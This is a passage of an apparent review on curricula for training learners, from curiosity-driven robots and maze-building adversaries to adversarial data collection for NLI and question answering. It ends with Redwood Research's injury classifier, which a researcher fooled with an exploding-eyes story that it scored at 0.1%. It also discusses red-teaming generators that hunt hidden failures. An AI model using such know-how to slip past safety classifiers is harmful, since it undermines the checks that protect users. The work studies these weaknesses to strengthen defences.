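5. The robot samples some possible actions, finds the region each one belongs to, and takes the action whose region shows the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, which keeps evidence coming in about neglected regions.

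Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this in a simulation where a two-wheeled robot had to predict its distance from a toy that reacted to sound. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random, which built noise into the task. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels, which was harder to predict but learnable.

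The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later moved on to those that made it stand still. It rarely used the sounds that made the toy move at random. Oudeyer and colleagues compared it with a robot that sought out the largest expected errors and one that acted at random, and tested all three on the harder but learnable sounds. The random robot led at first, because a third of its actions used those sounds while the progress-seeking robot was still using the easy ones. After about 3,000 actions, the progress-seeking robot switched to the harder sounds and soon overtook the random one. Over 100 repetitions, the progress-seeking robot's error reached its final level about 2.6 times faster than the random robot's, and that level was lower. The error-seeking robot also did worse than the progress-seeking one because it spent its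 time on uninteresting situations, but it was not included in the repeated runs.

The better-known Playground experiment used a physical robot, a Sony AIBO, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or bash with a leg, and five continuous numbers controlled the details of these movements. Its sensors detected only whether an object was visible, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing, but the robot wasn't told this, and random movements almost never produced a successful bite or bash.

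In one run, which took nearly a day, the robot began with random actions, then spent a period just looking around, then bit and later bashed in all directions. It next looked around one of the objects, then concentrated on biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally on bashing the toy that could be bashed. To see how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of regular successful bashing in 78% of them. The full sequence, from looking to badly aimed actions to well-aimed ones, appeared in 34%.

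Nobody had programmed the robot to bite or bash, so the experiment shows that rewarding learning progress alone can produce a sensible curriculum. But the experiment included no robot with a different reward, so we can't conclude that other rewards would have done worse.

### Impossible goals and forgotten skills

Oudeyer and a co-author later applied the idea to goals, in a system called SAGG-RIAC. The robot picks an effect, such as a place for its hand to reach, and tries to achieve it, rather than picking a movement and predicting its effect. An arm with many joints can put its hand in the same place in countless ways, and a robot that explores movements spends much of its time discovering them. A robot that explores goals learns to reach more places, but it can also choose impossible goals.

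The main tests used a simulated arm with 15 joints and measured how close it could get to 100 reachable positions it had not chosen itself. When almost all the available goals were within reach, choosing goals by progress beat choosing them at random, and both beat exploring movements instead of goals. The researchers then enlarged the space of goals to about 100 times the reachable area. Only the arm that followed progress still learned efficiently, while the one with random goals spent most of its time trying to reach impossible positions. But in spaces 400 and 900 times the reachable area, the progress-based method, SAGG-RIAC, did worse than making random movements. The arm has to succeed somewhere before it can detect progress, and when nearly every goal is out of reach, it may take a very long time to find the few it can reach. The researchers concluded that a person still had to set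 rough limits on the space of goals.

SAGG-RIAC uses absolute progress, so that a region becomes more interesting whether the robot is getting better or worse there:

interest is proportional to |recent competence − earlier competence|

If a robot's success rate at a skill drops from 0.9 to 0.6, perhaps because part of its body has broken, its ordinary progress is −0.3. Rewarding ordinary progress would therefore lead the robot to avoid the skill it most needs to practice. Rewarding absolute progress, which is 0.3 here, would lead it to practice the skill again. Neural networks have the same problem, since training on new tasks often damages old skills. If a safety-trained model becomes vulnerable to an old attack again, rewarding absolute progress would direct training back to that attack.

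Rewarding absolute progress can lead a learner to pursue goals it cannot reach. Early in one run, the simulated arm spent a while aiming almost entirely at places beyond its reach. The program had so far divided the space only coarsely, and some large, mostly unreachable regions included a small reachable edge that the arm had already mastered. Average competence in these regions started high and fell as the arm tried the rest, and the program counted that fall as interesting.

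The absolute value also weakens the protection against noise, because chance rises and falls in competence no longer cancel out. If an activity succeeds at random half the time, the average of the latest 50 attempts typically differs from the average of the 50 before by about 0.08, however long the robot continues. For a skill that improves steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 attempts, the typical difference halfway through is about 0.09. A robot choosing in proportion to these estimates would therefore practice the two almost equally. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but makes the robot slower to detect real changes.

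Another difficulty is deciding which goals belong together. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches in earlier systems. Some systems, like ALP-GMM by Portelas and colleagues, learn to partition the space of goals automatically, but this works only when a few numbers can describe each goal. Others rely on groups defined by an expert, like the goal modules in CURIOUS, a 2019 system by Colas and colleagues. *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025) explains that CURIOUS uses absolute progress to choose both which module to practice and which past experience to replay.

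Grouping goals can hide differences between the goals in a group, and researchers who use groups usually assume that practice in one group has no effect on another. Both problems are serious for goals written in ordinary language, because there may be millions of them with overlapping meanings.

### People choosing what to learn

Psychologists proposed something like the learnability reward long before computer scientists did. Oudeyer and colleagues cite Daniel Berlyne's observation that people find intermediate novelty the most rewarding, and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, which holds that people enjoy activities slightly above their current skill. A preference for learning progress would often lead people to choose the same tasks, since they tend to improve most at tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

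An activity with random answers, like the random-label problems, helps separate the two explanations. Someone who looks only for a 50% success rate should continue with it, while someone who tracks improvement should lose interest. In a 2021 study, Ten and colleagues gave people a choice of activities, including an unlearnable one, and concluded that people monitor their learning progress when deciding what to explore.

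Gaven and colleagues cite three further studies in support, two of them with children. In one, both progress and novelty guided four-year-olds' exploration, so progress is probably only part of what people respond to. The human studies make it plausible that a learner can track its own progress well enough to act on it. They are weaker evidence about which reward produces the best learner, because people don't necessarily choose to practice what would improve them most.

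### Predicting progress with a language model

Gaven and colleagues built MAGELLAN to estimate learning progress over a large set of goals written in words. Their test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which an agent receives an instruction and a list of the objects present. The instruction may be to pick something up or to grow a plant or animal. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions. The agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore such as a baby cow, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible, but the agent is not told this.

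The main experiment used 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent that picked goals at random would pick a carnivore goal only about once in every thousand attempts.

The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. MAGELLAN adds a predictor of the agent's own success, which works as follows:

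1. A second copy of the language model, with its own adjustable parameters, reads the goal and the list of objects.
2. A small network converts the model's internal representation of this text into a probability that the agent will succeed.
3. The predictor trains on the results of the agent's latest 5,000 attempts, so its estimates follow the agent as it changes.
4. The program keeps earlier versions of the predictor. The absolute progress on a goal is the difference between what the current version and the oldest stored version predict for it: |p now − p earlier|.
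5. The program picks goals in proportion to their absolute progress. At first it picks all of them at random instead, and this share gradually falls to 20%.

The predictor takes the goal as text, so results on one goal also change its estimates for similar ones. If the agent learns to grow carrots, the predicted success rate for tomatoes rises too, and the program can detect progress on goals that the agent has never tried. The alternative is to test the agent on every goal at regular intervals, which would take 25,000 extra episodes each time, even with only one attempt per goal.

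Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals, running each eight times for 500,000 episodes. One picked goals at random, another kept a separate record of results for every goal, and a third kept records for groups of goals defined by an expert, with all the impossible goals in a separate group. The table shows whether the agent reached a 90% success rate in every category of possible goal, and the average gap between predicted and actual success on goals held back from training.

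| Method | Gap on unseen goals | 90% in every category |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No predictions | No |
| Separate record for each goal | 0.53 | No |
| Expert groups | 0.09 | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | 0.11 | Yes |

MAGELLAN predicted how well the agent would do almost as accurately as the method that was given expert-defined groups of goals, although the agent learned somewhat faster with the groups. Both methods overestimated how well the agent would do on unseen carnivore goals, with an average gap of about 0.3. Training the predictor also had to change the language model's representations of the goals. When Gaven and colleagues froze the model and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants.

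In a further test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN recognised the new carnivore goals as similar and kept selecting them, outperforming random choice and the separate records. But when the agent had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on anything else, MAGELLAN had no advantage, because learning progress can guide the choice of goals only when the agent is progressing on some of them.

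This is also why the experiment used a selected set of goals. The full game has about 20 million goals, of which 92% are impossible and most of the rest only involve picking something up. Gaven and colleagues found that random exploration of the full set would take too long to discover any goals with learning progress, so they made the impossible ones rarer.

The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn to estimate progress efficiently. It is much weaker evidence on whether progress is the right reward, because every method except random choice used progress. A learnability reward would also have avoided Little-Zoo's impossible goals, since the agent always fails at them. The game is also deterministic and contains nothing like the toy that moves at random, where progress should have its clearest advantage.

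### Choosing goals and searching for hidden failures

All these learners choose from a range of actions or goals that a researcher has defined. Even SAGG-RIAC, which generates its own goals, picks them as coordinates inside a fixed space. An adversarial generator for a language model has to write its examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the possible texts into regions of high and low progress. MAGELLAN suggests a way to predict progress on an existing text, but coming up with the text is often the hard part of red teaming.

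A robot on a play mat can safely leave an activity once its errors there stop falling, because the toys stay where they are and nobody is hiding failures from it. In safety, a region that looks mastered may still contain an attack that nobody has tried, like the rare phrase that makes the shop's agent reveal an address, and a generator rewarded for progress would already have stopped searching there. MAGELLAN could reach the rare carnivore goals partly because they share steps with more common ones, but a hidden failure may have little in common with the failures already found.

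One option is to reward the search by one criterion and select the training examples by another. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) does this in simulated grid worlds. A search agent explores each world and earns more reward for reaching situations that the learner would struggle to reproduce. A filter then picks training goals of intermediate difficulty from the situations the agent visited. Because the agent has already reached every candidate goal, none is physically impossible. The learner adapted to new tasks better than learners trained from scratch or with other curricula.

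In safety training, a similar division would let the generator keep looking for the worst failures while a separate rule chose which ones to train on. Pappalardo's filter would need to change, however, because it normally skips goals at which the learner always fails, and developers most need to fix the attacks that work every time.

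## Curriculum experiments in simulated worlds

Few of the robot experiments compared different rewards on the same learner. Such comparisons are easier to run in simulated mazes, racetracks and puzzles, where researchers can train dozens of copies of one agent and change only how a teacher picks their tasks. The teacher is the generator in these studies, although in many of them it chooses from existing tasks instead of creating new ones.

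### Progress signals against picking tasks at random

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) rewarded a teacher for the progress a neural network made on each batch of examples, divided by the time the batch took to process. The teacher was a bandit algorithm, which shifts its choices towards options that have recently produced high rewards but still occasionally tries the others.

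"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" compares several definitions of progress. Prediction gain is the fall in the network's loss on a batch after training on that batch. Self-prediction gain is the fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same task. Mean prediction gain is the fall in loss on a batch from a task drawn at random from the full set, so it comes closest to a measured-gain reward. Complexity gains estimate how much more information the network's weights contain, regardless of its accuracy.

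Prediction gain is biased toward noisy tasks. Graves and colleagues show that, on average, it equals the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradients within the task. This happens because training on a batch nearly always lowers the loss on that batch, even if the network has learned nothing that applies to other examples. Self-prediction gain removes the bias by measuring the loss on a second batch from the same task, but this makes the estimate noisier.

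One experiment used 169 copying tasks, in which the network read a sequence of 1 to 13 random patterns and reproduced it 1 to 13 times. A network trained only on the hardest version learned nothing. Networks learned somewhat faster with prediction gain and self-prediction gain than with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often. One complexity gain took about half as long as uniform sampling, but in networks trained by a different method. In another experiment, with 20 kinds of question about short stories, prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling, and self-prediction gain beat it by less. The other signals available to conventionally trained networks, including mean prediction gain, matched uniform sampling or did worse.

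Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that the tasks on which the network is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway, so sampling all tasks equally works like a curriculum with some wasted examples. This can only work if useful tasks make up a reasonable share of the mixture. Useful tasks were too small a share in Little-Zoo, the text game in which random choice failed.

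In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) rewarded the teacher for the slope of the learner's score on each task. Most versions of the teacher worked better with the absolute value of the slope, which counters forgetting, as in the robot experiments. They ran each experiment three times.

In their arithmetic experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. The progress-based teachers beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum when the tasks had a single order of difficulty. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) later used the addition task to test a teacher that tracks how well the learner has mastered each task. The network needed significantly fewer examples with this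 teacher than with the progress-based ones.

Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent in Minecraft to reach a target through four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that practised only this task made no progress, and one that practised an even mixture of five tasks improved slowly. The progress-based teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned curriculum, without anyone having to decide how long to spend on each task.

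### Goals of intermediate difficulty

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to propose goals that the learner reached between 10% and 90% of the time. The learner, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, had to walk to any requested spot in an open square or a U-shaped maze and was rewarded only on arrival. A third of its practice goals came from a store of earlier ones, to prevent forgetting.

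Each method was run ten times and scored by its average success rate over all reachable spots. Training on goals of intermediate difficulty was faster than every practical alternative in both settings. Uniform sampling wasted most attempts on spots the robot couldn't reach. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal taught the robot to stand still. SAGG-RIAC, the progress-based method from the previous section, did better than both of these but became biased towards areas it had already divided finely.

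Only about a fifth of the proposed goals were of intermediate difficulty, but the robot learned almost as fast as it did with an impractical method that checked the difficulty of every goal before using it.

In an appendix, Florensa and colleagues compared intermediate difficulty with learning progress directly. They kept their goal-proposing network but trained it to propose goals on which the robot was improving. The learning curves were very similar, although measuring progress took extra attempts. This suggests that SAGG-RIAC performed worse because of how it divided up the space of goals, not because it used learning progress as its criterion.

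The two criteria would probably select similar goals in this experiment. The researchers estimated each success rate from at most four attempts, so the 10% and 90% limits required at least one success and one failure. They also assumed that the robot could learn to reach any feasible goal reliably. The two criteria would disagree if a judge accepted half of all answers by chance, but the experiment had nothing similar.

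### An adversary that builds the world

Dennis and colleagues gave the generator more freedom. Their adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. One version, the minimax adversary, was rewarded only for the agent's failure, so it had the usual incentive to wall off the goal.

Their alternative, called PAIRED, trains two learners. The protagonist is the one the developer wants to improve, and the antagonist is there to show what is possible. Each round works as follows:

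1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both learners attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

The adversary therefore gets no reward for walling off the goal. Agents score higher when they solve a maze faster, so the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

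PAIRED's estimate subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, so it also rewards mazes with inconsistent results, as a learnability reward does. Suppose the two learners are equally good and each solves a maze half the time, scoring 1 when it succeeds. After several attempts, the antagonist's best score will almost certainly be 1, while the protagonist's average will be about 0.5. The adversary then receives a reward of 0.5 although neither learner is ahead.

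Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes without further training, using five training runs per method and ten attempts per run. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for the minimax adversary and none for random mazes. In another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts, and agents trained with the other two methods never did. Using a population of minimax adversaries didn't help agents solve longer mazes during training either.

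The minimax adversary also made the task impossible for a simulated one-legged robot whose joints it could push. The researchers limited the adversary's strength at first and raised it over 300 rounds of training. Once it reached full strength, the robot could not hop and its reward fell to zero. The PAIRED adversary had an incentive to keep the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with unfamiliar masses and levels of friction.

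### Narrowing in learned adversaries

PAIRED often performed worse than its theory predicted. Mediratta and colleagues found one reason in a car-racing game, where the adversary draws a track by placing 12 points. Early tracks suited the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. The adversary could then earn reward for regret on very simple tracks, so the tracks became simpler and the protagonist learned little from them. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't get around tracks that were easy for the antagonist.

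The adversary narrowed the range of mazes it designed. Mediratta and colleagues tried two fixes: giving the adversary and both learners a bonus for unpredictable choices, and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

The comparison method was Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which has no learned adversary. PLR generates mazes or other worlds, called levels, at random. It scores each level by an estimate of regret, stores the highest-scoring ones and trains the learner on them repeatedly. In the robust version, the learner trains only on stored levels. The table shows average success on 12 unseen mazes after training on mazes with 25 walls, over five runs.

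| Training method | Success on test mazes |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with a variety bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Much of PAIRED's weakness came from narrowing, because the variety bonus nearly doubled the success rate without changing how PAIRED measures regret. Some of the improvement may have come from the learners' own exploration bonus. With both repairs and imitation in both directions, PAIRED clearly beat robust PLR on simulated versions of real Formula 1 tracks.

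ACCEL, a successor to PLR, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, which can turn a simple maze into a complicated one over many rounds. When Mediratta and colleagues replaced PAIRED's adversary with this kind of random editing, a two-legged walking robot improved but still did worse than with ACCEL. PLR and ACCEL are less prone to narrowing because they keep getting new levels at random, regardless of what the teacher has rewarded before.

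### What the regret estimates actually measured

PLR and ACCEL train only one learner, so they estimate regret from that learner's predictions of its own score. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the highest score the learner has achieved on a level minus the score it now predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed the learner's predictions.

Rutherford and colleagues checked these estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses distance sensors to cross a cluttered map of 11 by 11 metres. They collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with p(1 − p) and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it also rated many levels highly that the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot sees too little of the map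 to predict its score well.

They also measured the levels that each method stored for practice, averaged over training.

| Method | Average success rate | Average p(1 − p), out of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

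PLR and ACCEL used estimates of regret to look for the levels where the learner had the most room to improve, but they mostly stored levels it could already solve. Any experiment that uses these estimates is therefore poor evidence about regret as a reward.

In Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability, the learner regularly attempts thousands of random levels without training on them. The program stores the levels with the highest p(1 − p), and the learner then trains on these, sometimes mixed with random ones. The extra attempts add little time because the simulator runs them in parallel. A full JaxNav run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR, and for the main comparison the researchers shortened their method's training to make up the difference.

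Hand-designed test mazes reflect their designers' ideas of what is difficult, so the researchers added a test of each agent's own weaknesses. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels and found the small percentage on which each agent did worst. Each agent then attempted its worst levels again, so that bad luck in the first round didn't count against it.

In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did much better on the worst ones. The same was true in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, where most methods also did equally well on hand-designed tests. Sampling for Learnability also did best with four robots sharing a map and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules change from level to level. An average over ordinary cases would have hidden much of the benefit, and safety tests that rely on such averages could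 miss similar differences.

### A failure reward that works

Rutherford and colleagues also tested a version of their method that ranked levels by the failure reward, 1 − p, but drew only from solvable levels, where this reward is close to true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, this version was the only one to match Sampling for Learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When the researchers let unsolvable levels back in, it performed poorly because it selected them. Favoring hard levels did no harm in this experiment as long as every level had a solution.

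A further comparison tested other forms of the learnability reward, all of which gave zero to levels that the learner always or never solved. A flat reward for all other levels did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. A reward close to 1 − p for levels with mixed results did about as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Excluding the two extremes therefore accounts for a good part of the benefit. Favouring levels solved about half the time adds to it, and only p(1 − p) worked well in both worlds.

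In 2025, Monette and colleagues again compared regret and learnability as rewards, running a practical version of their convergent method ten times with each. In Minigrid they could calculate regret exactly, and rewarding it produced by far the best results on each agent's worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid they could only estimate regret, and their teacher beat earlier methods only when they rewarded learnability.

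They also tested Craftax, a survival game that gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail. They first replaced p(1 − p) with the spread of the learner's scores, but in several worlds the spread was large on levels where the learner did very badly. So they reduced the reward for levels whose average score was far from the typical one. This version beat the best earlier method, and so did Sampling for Learnability with the same reward. The convergence guarantee covers regret but not learnability, so it doesn't apply to the version that won in XLand-Minigrid and Craftax.

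Exact regret can still be a poor training signal when the learner lacks information, as in the stagnation argument about two identical T-shaped mazes. Beukman and colleagues built several worlds to test this. When robust PLR used exact regret to choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, it trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary test mazes.

The clearest case was a game in which an agent had to find the one correct lever out of 64. The teacher could show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards and penalties by ten. PLR almost always hid the answer, so the agent learned to guess. With the answer hidden, it was right about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible. An agent trained with ReMiDi, the researchers' method of solving the game in rounds, guessed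 equally well and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

The results were similar for four simulated walking robots when the teacher could replace a walking task with one that required guessing an arbitrary action. A four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR, and a two-legged robot scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with PLR. A minimax teacher did about as badly as PLR.

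Beukman and colleagues designed these worlds to produce stagnation, and they note that it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for a teacher to keep choosing only the levels with the highest regret. ReMiDi also requires knowing whether two levels look identical to the agent. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their simulations, but it would be much harder for conversations.

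### What the simulator supplies

Teachers that select from random levels depend on some of those levels being useful. Scattering walls over a grid produces plenty of solvable mazes, but random strings of words almost never form a working attack on a language model. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that random generation may become infeasible when the space of possible levels is vast. Safety training therefore usually needs a learned generator, which brings the narrowing that PLR and ACCEL largely avoid.

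A simulator also scores every attempt exactly. The robot has either reached the goal or it hasn't, so a success rate of 0.5 means that the robot's behaviour is inconsistent. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic worlds with pass-or-fail results. In safety training, the judge is often another language model, and a success rate of 0.5 may only mean that the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. Selecting for learnability would then favour the judge's borderline cases, as it favoured the coin-flip mathematics problems described earlier.

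Researchers can also check whether a maze has a solution by running a path-finding program. This check made the failure reward competitive in JaxNav. Safety training has no equivalent program, but where a developer can write an acceptable response to an attack, showing it to the judge would be a quick test of solvability. If the judge rejects that response, the attack is suspect. The test is weaker where people disagree about the right response. A question about lethal doses of a medicine may come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning, and if the wording is identical, the learner cannot tell the two apart, as in the T-maze.

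## Classifiers trained on the examples that fooled them

Researchers who collect adversarial text often ask people to check the examples, because no path-finding program can do it. From 2019 to 2022, several teams paid workers to write examples that the current model got wrong, had other workers check the answers, and trained new models on the examples. The writers acted as the generator, and their bonus for fooling the model was a failure reward.

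These experiments trained small models to pick a label or find an answer in a passage. Today's language models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiments are still useful because they tested the models on ordinary examples as well as adversarial ones.

### How Adversarial NLI worked

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a sentence, called the hypothesis, relates to a passage. The passage may show that the hypothesis is true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leave the matter open (neutral). Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected examples in three rounds, each of which worked like this:

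1. A worker receives a short passage and one of the three labels, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The current model predicts the label, and the worker sees how much probability it gave to each one. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the label. A third person settles disagreements. The writer gets a bonus if the checkers confirm the failure.
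4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new and existing data, and the next round begins with that model as the target.

In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That statement follows from the passage, but the model predicted "neutral".

Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as failures (9.5% of all examples). Without the checks, the rest would have entered the data with doubtful labels.

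Training on the workers' new examples raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a leading model at the time, from 33% (the same as guessing) to 54% on the adversarial test sets. Its accuracy on two ordinary NLI collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, changed by less than half a point. The results were similar when Nie and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary training data with adversarial data, keeping the total constant.

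They also found that confirmed failures were much more valuable for training than unchecked examples. But the training set included unchecked attempts that the model had labelled correctly, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing failures from the benefit of checking them.

The researchers rotated between several models in the second and third rounds to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The workers' tactics changed, with numerical reasoning falling from 38% of sampled first-round examples to less than 20% of sampled third-round examples. The model may have improved at handling numbers, but the third round also introduced new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction.

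### One round with randomly assigned workers

*Adversarial NLI* had no comparison group writing about the same passages without a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 workers to one of three groups, which wrote questions to fool the model BERT, questions to fool the model ELECTRA, or questions about the passage with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay. The first two groups also earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay.

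The researchers then built three training sets from the BERT experiment, each with about 11,300 questions. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and another contained questions drawn at random from the same workers' output, whether or not they had fooled it. The third contained questions from workers who had no model to fool. All three sets had the same number of questions for any given passage.

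The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. Only the first two tests are adversarial.

| Test set | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random draw from the same workers | No model to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
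| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests and worsened them on most others. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside test sets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. Adding the 23,100 questions from the original training set reduced the damage but did not remove it.

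Comparing the first two columns is the most direct test of selecting examples by model failure, because the workers and their incentives were the same. Classifiers trained only on successful attacks usually did worse than those trained on a random sample that included unsuccessful ones, even on most of the adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

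Bad labels may explain part of this. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if too many of those were faulty. Some faulty questions must have remained. A model is especially likely to "fail" a question whose labeled answer is wrong, so selecting failures would have raised the share of faulty questions.

The range of questions also clearly narrowed. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions and 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore had fewer examples of a common type of question to learn from.

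### Twenty rounds on ten passages

BERT never changed while the workers attacked it, so they had no need to find new weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether repeated updates would help. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for a simplified NLI task with two labels, using only ten passages to make this affordable.

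One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model to fool. A second group tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and at least three other people checked each one. The training sets included every hypothesis that passed the check, whether or not it had fooled the model.

The final test contained about 1,000 examples that NLI researchers wrote to be varied and challenging, but not to fool a particular model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its advantage then disappeared, and by round 20 the model trained against a changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than it did. The model trained against a changing opponent was 84.4% accurate, which implies about 79% for the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

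The data show why writing against a changing model might help. As the model improved, workers fooled it less often and wrote increasingly complex sentences, while complexity in the other two groups stayed roughly constant. The hypotheses written against the changing model were also the least similar to one another. Those written against the fixed model were slightly more similar to one another than the ordinary ones were, although they used a wider vocabulary.

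These gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside NLI tests, models from all three groups performed about as well as the model they had started from, so the extra training had not made them better at inference in general.

### Whether the number of rounds explains the difference

The larger number of rounds partly explains why the two studies disagree. Ordinary data was ahead after four rounds and behind after 20, so a short study could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. When Wallace, Williams and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each of the three datasets, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against a fixed model and 85.8% with data written against a model that was updated. A little over half of the 2.7-point gain therefore came from giving writers a model to fool, and the rest from updating that model.

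The fixed-model group is also the closest match to the workers in the question-answering study, since both worked against a model that never changed. Model updates therefore can't explain why the fixed-model group's data beat ordinary data while the question-answering workers' data usually did worse.

One possible explanation for the different results is the amount of data per passage. The 20-round study ended with about 700 examples for each passage, compared with about three in the question-answering study. With 700 examples, even a group that favours certain tricks is likely to cover most of what a passage allows. The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues found harm on outside test sets. The 20-round study found neither harm nor benefit on outside tests, and its gains appeared on new questions about familiar passages. Stricter label checking may have helped too.

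Neither study included many rounds over a wide range of passages, which would be the fairest test for a general-purpose model. More rounds are also not guaranteed to keep helping. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a process that alternates between collecting examples and training a model, and proves that the model improves at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated process, in which some rounds depend on several earlier ones, guarantees more progress. The theorem does not show that progress always stalls after three rounds, and the NLI models kept improving for longer than that.

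### Redwood's classifier for injurious text

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training to avoid even a single catastrophic failure after deployment. The researchers used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to block any that described an injury.

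The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. Contractors first wrote examples unaided. A program then paraphrased earlier successful attacks. Finally, contractors rewrote examples using software that helped them find changes to fool the classifier.

The researchers later said that the tone of their first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on randomly sampled prompts and continuations, and it had not eliminated blatant failures. After publication, one researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of describing an injury.

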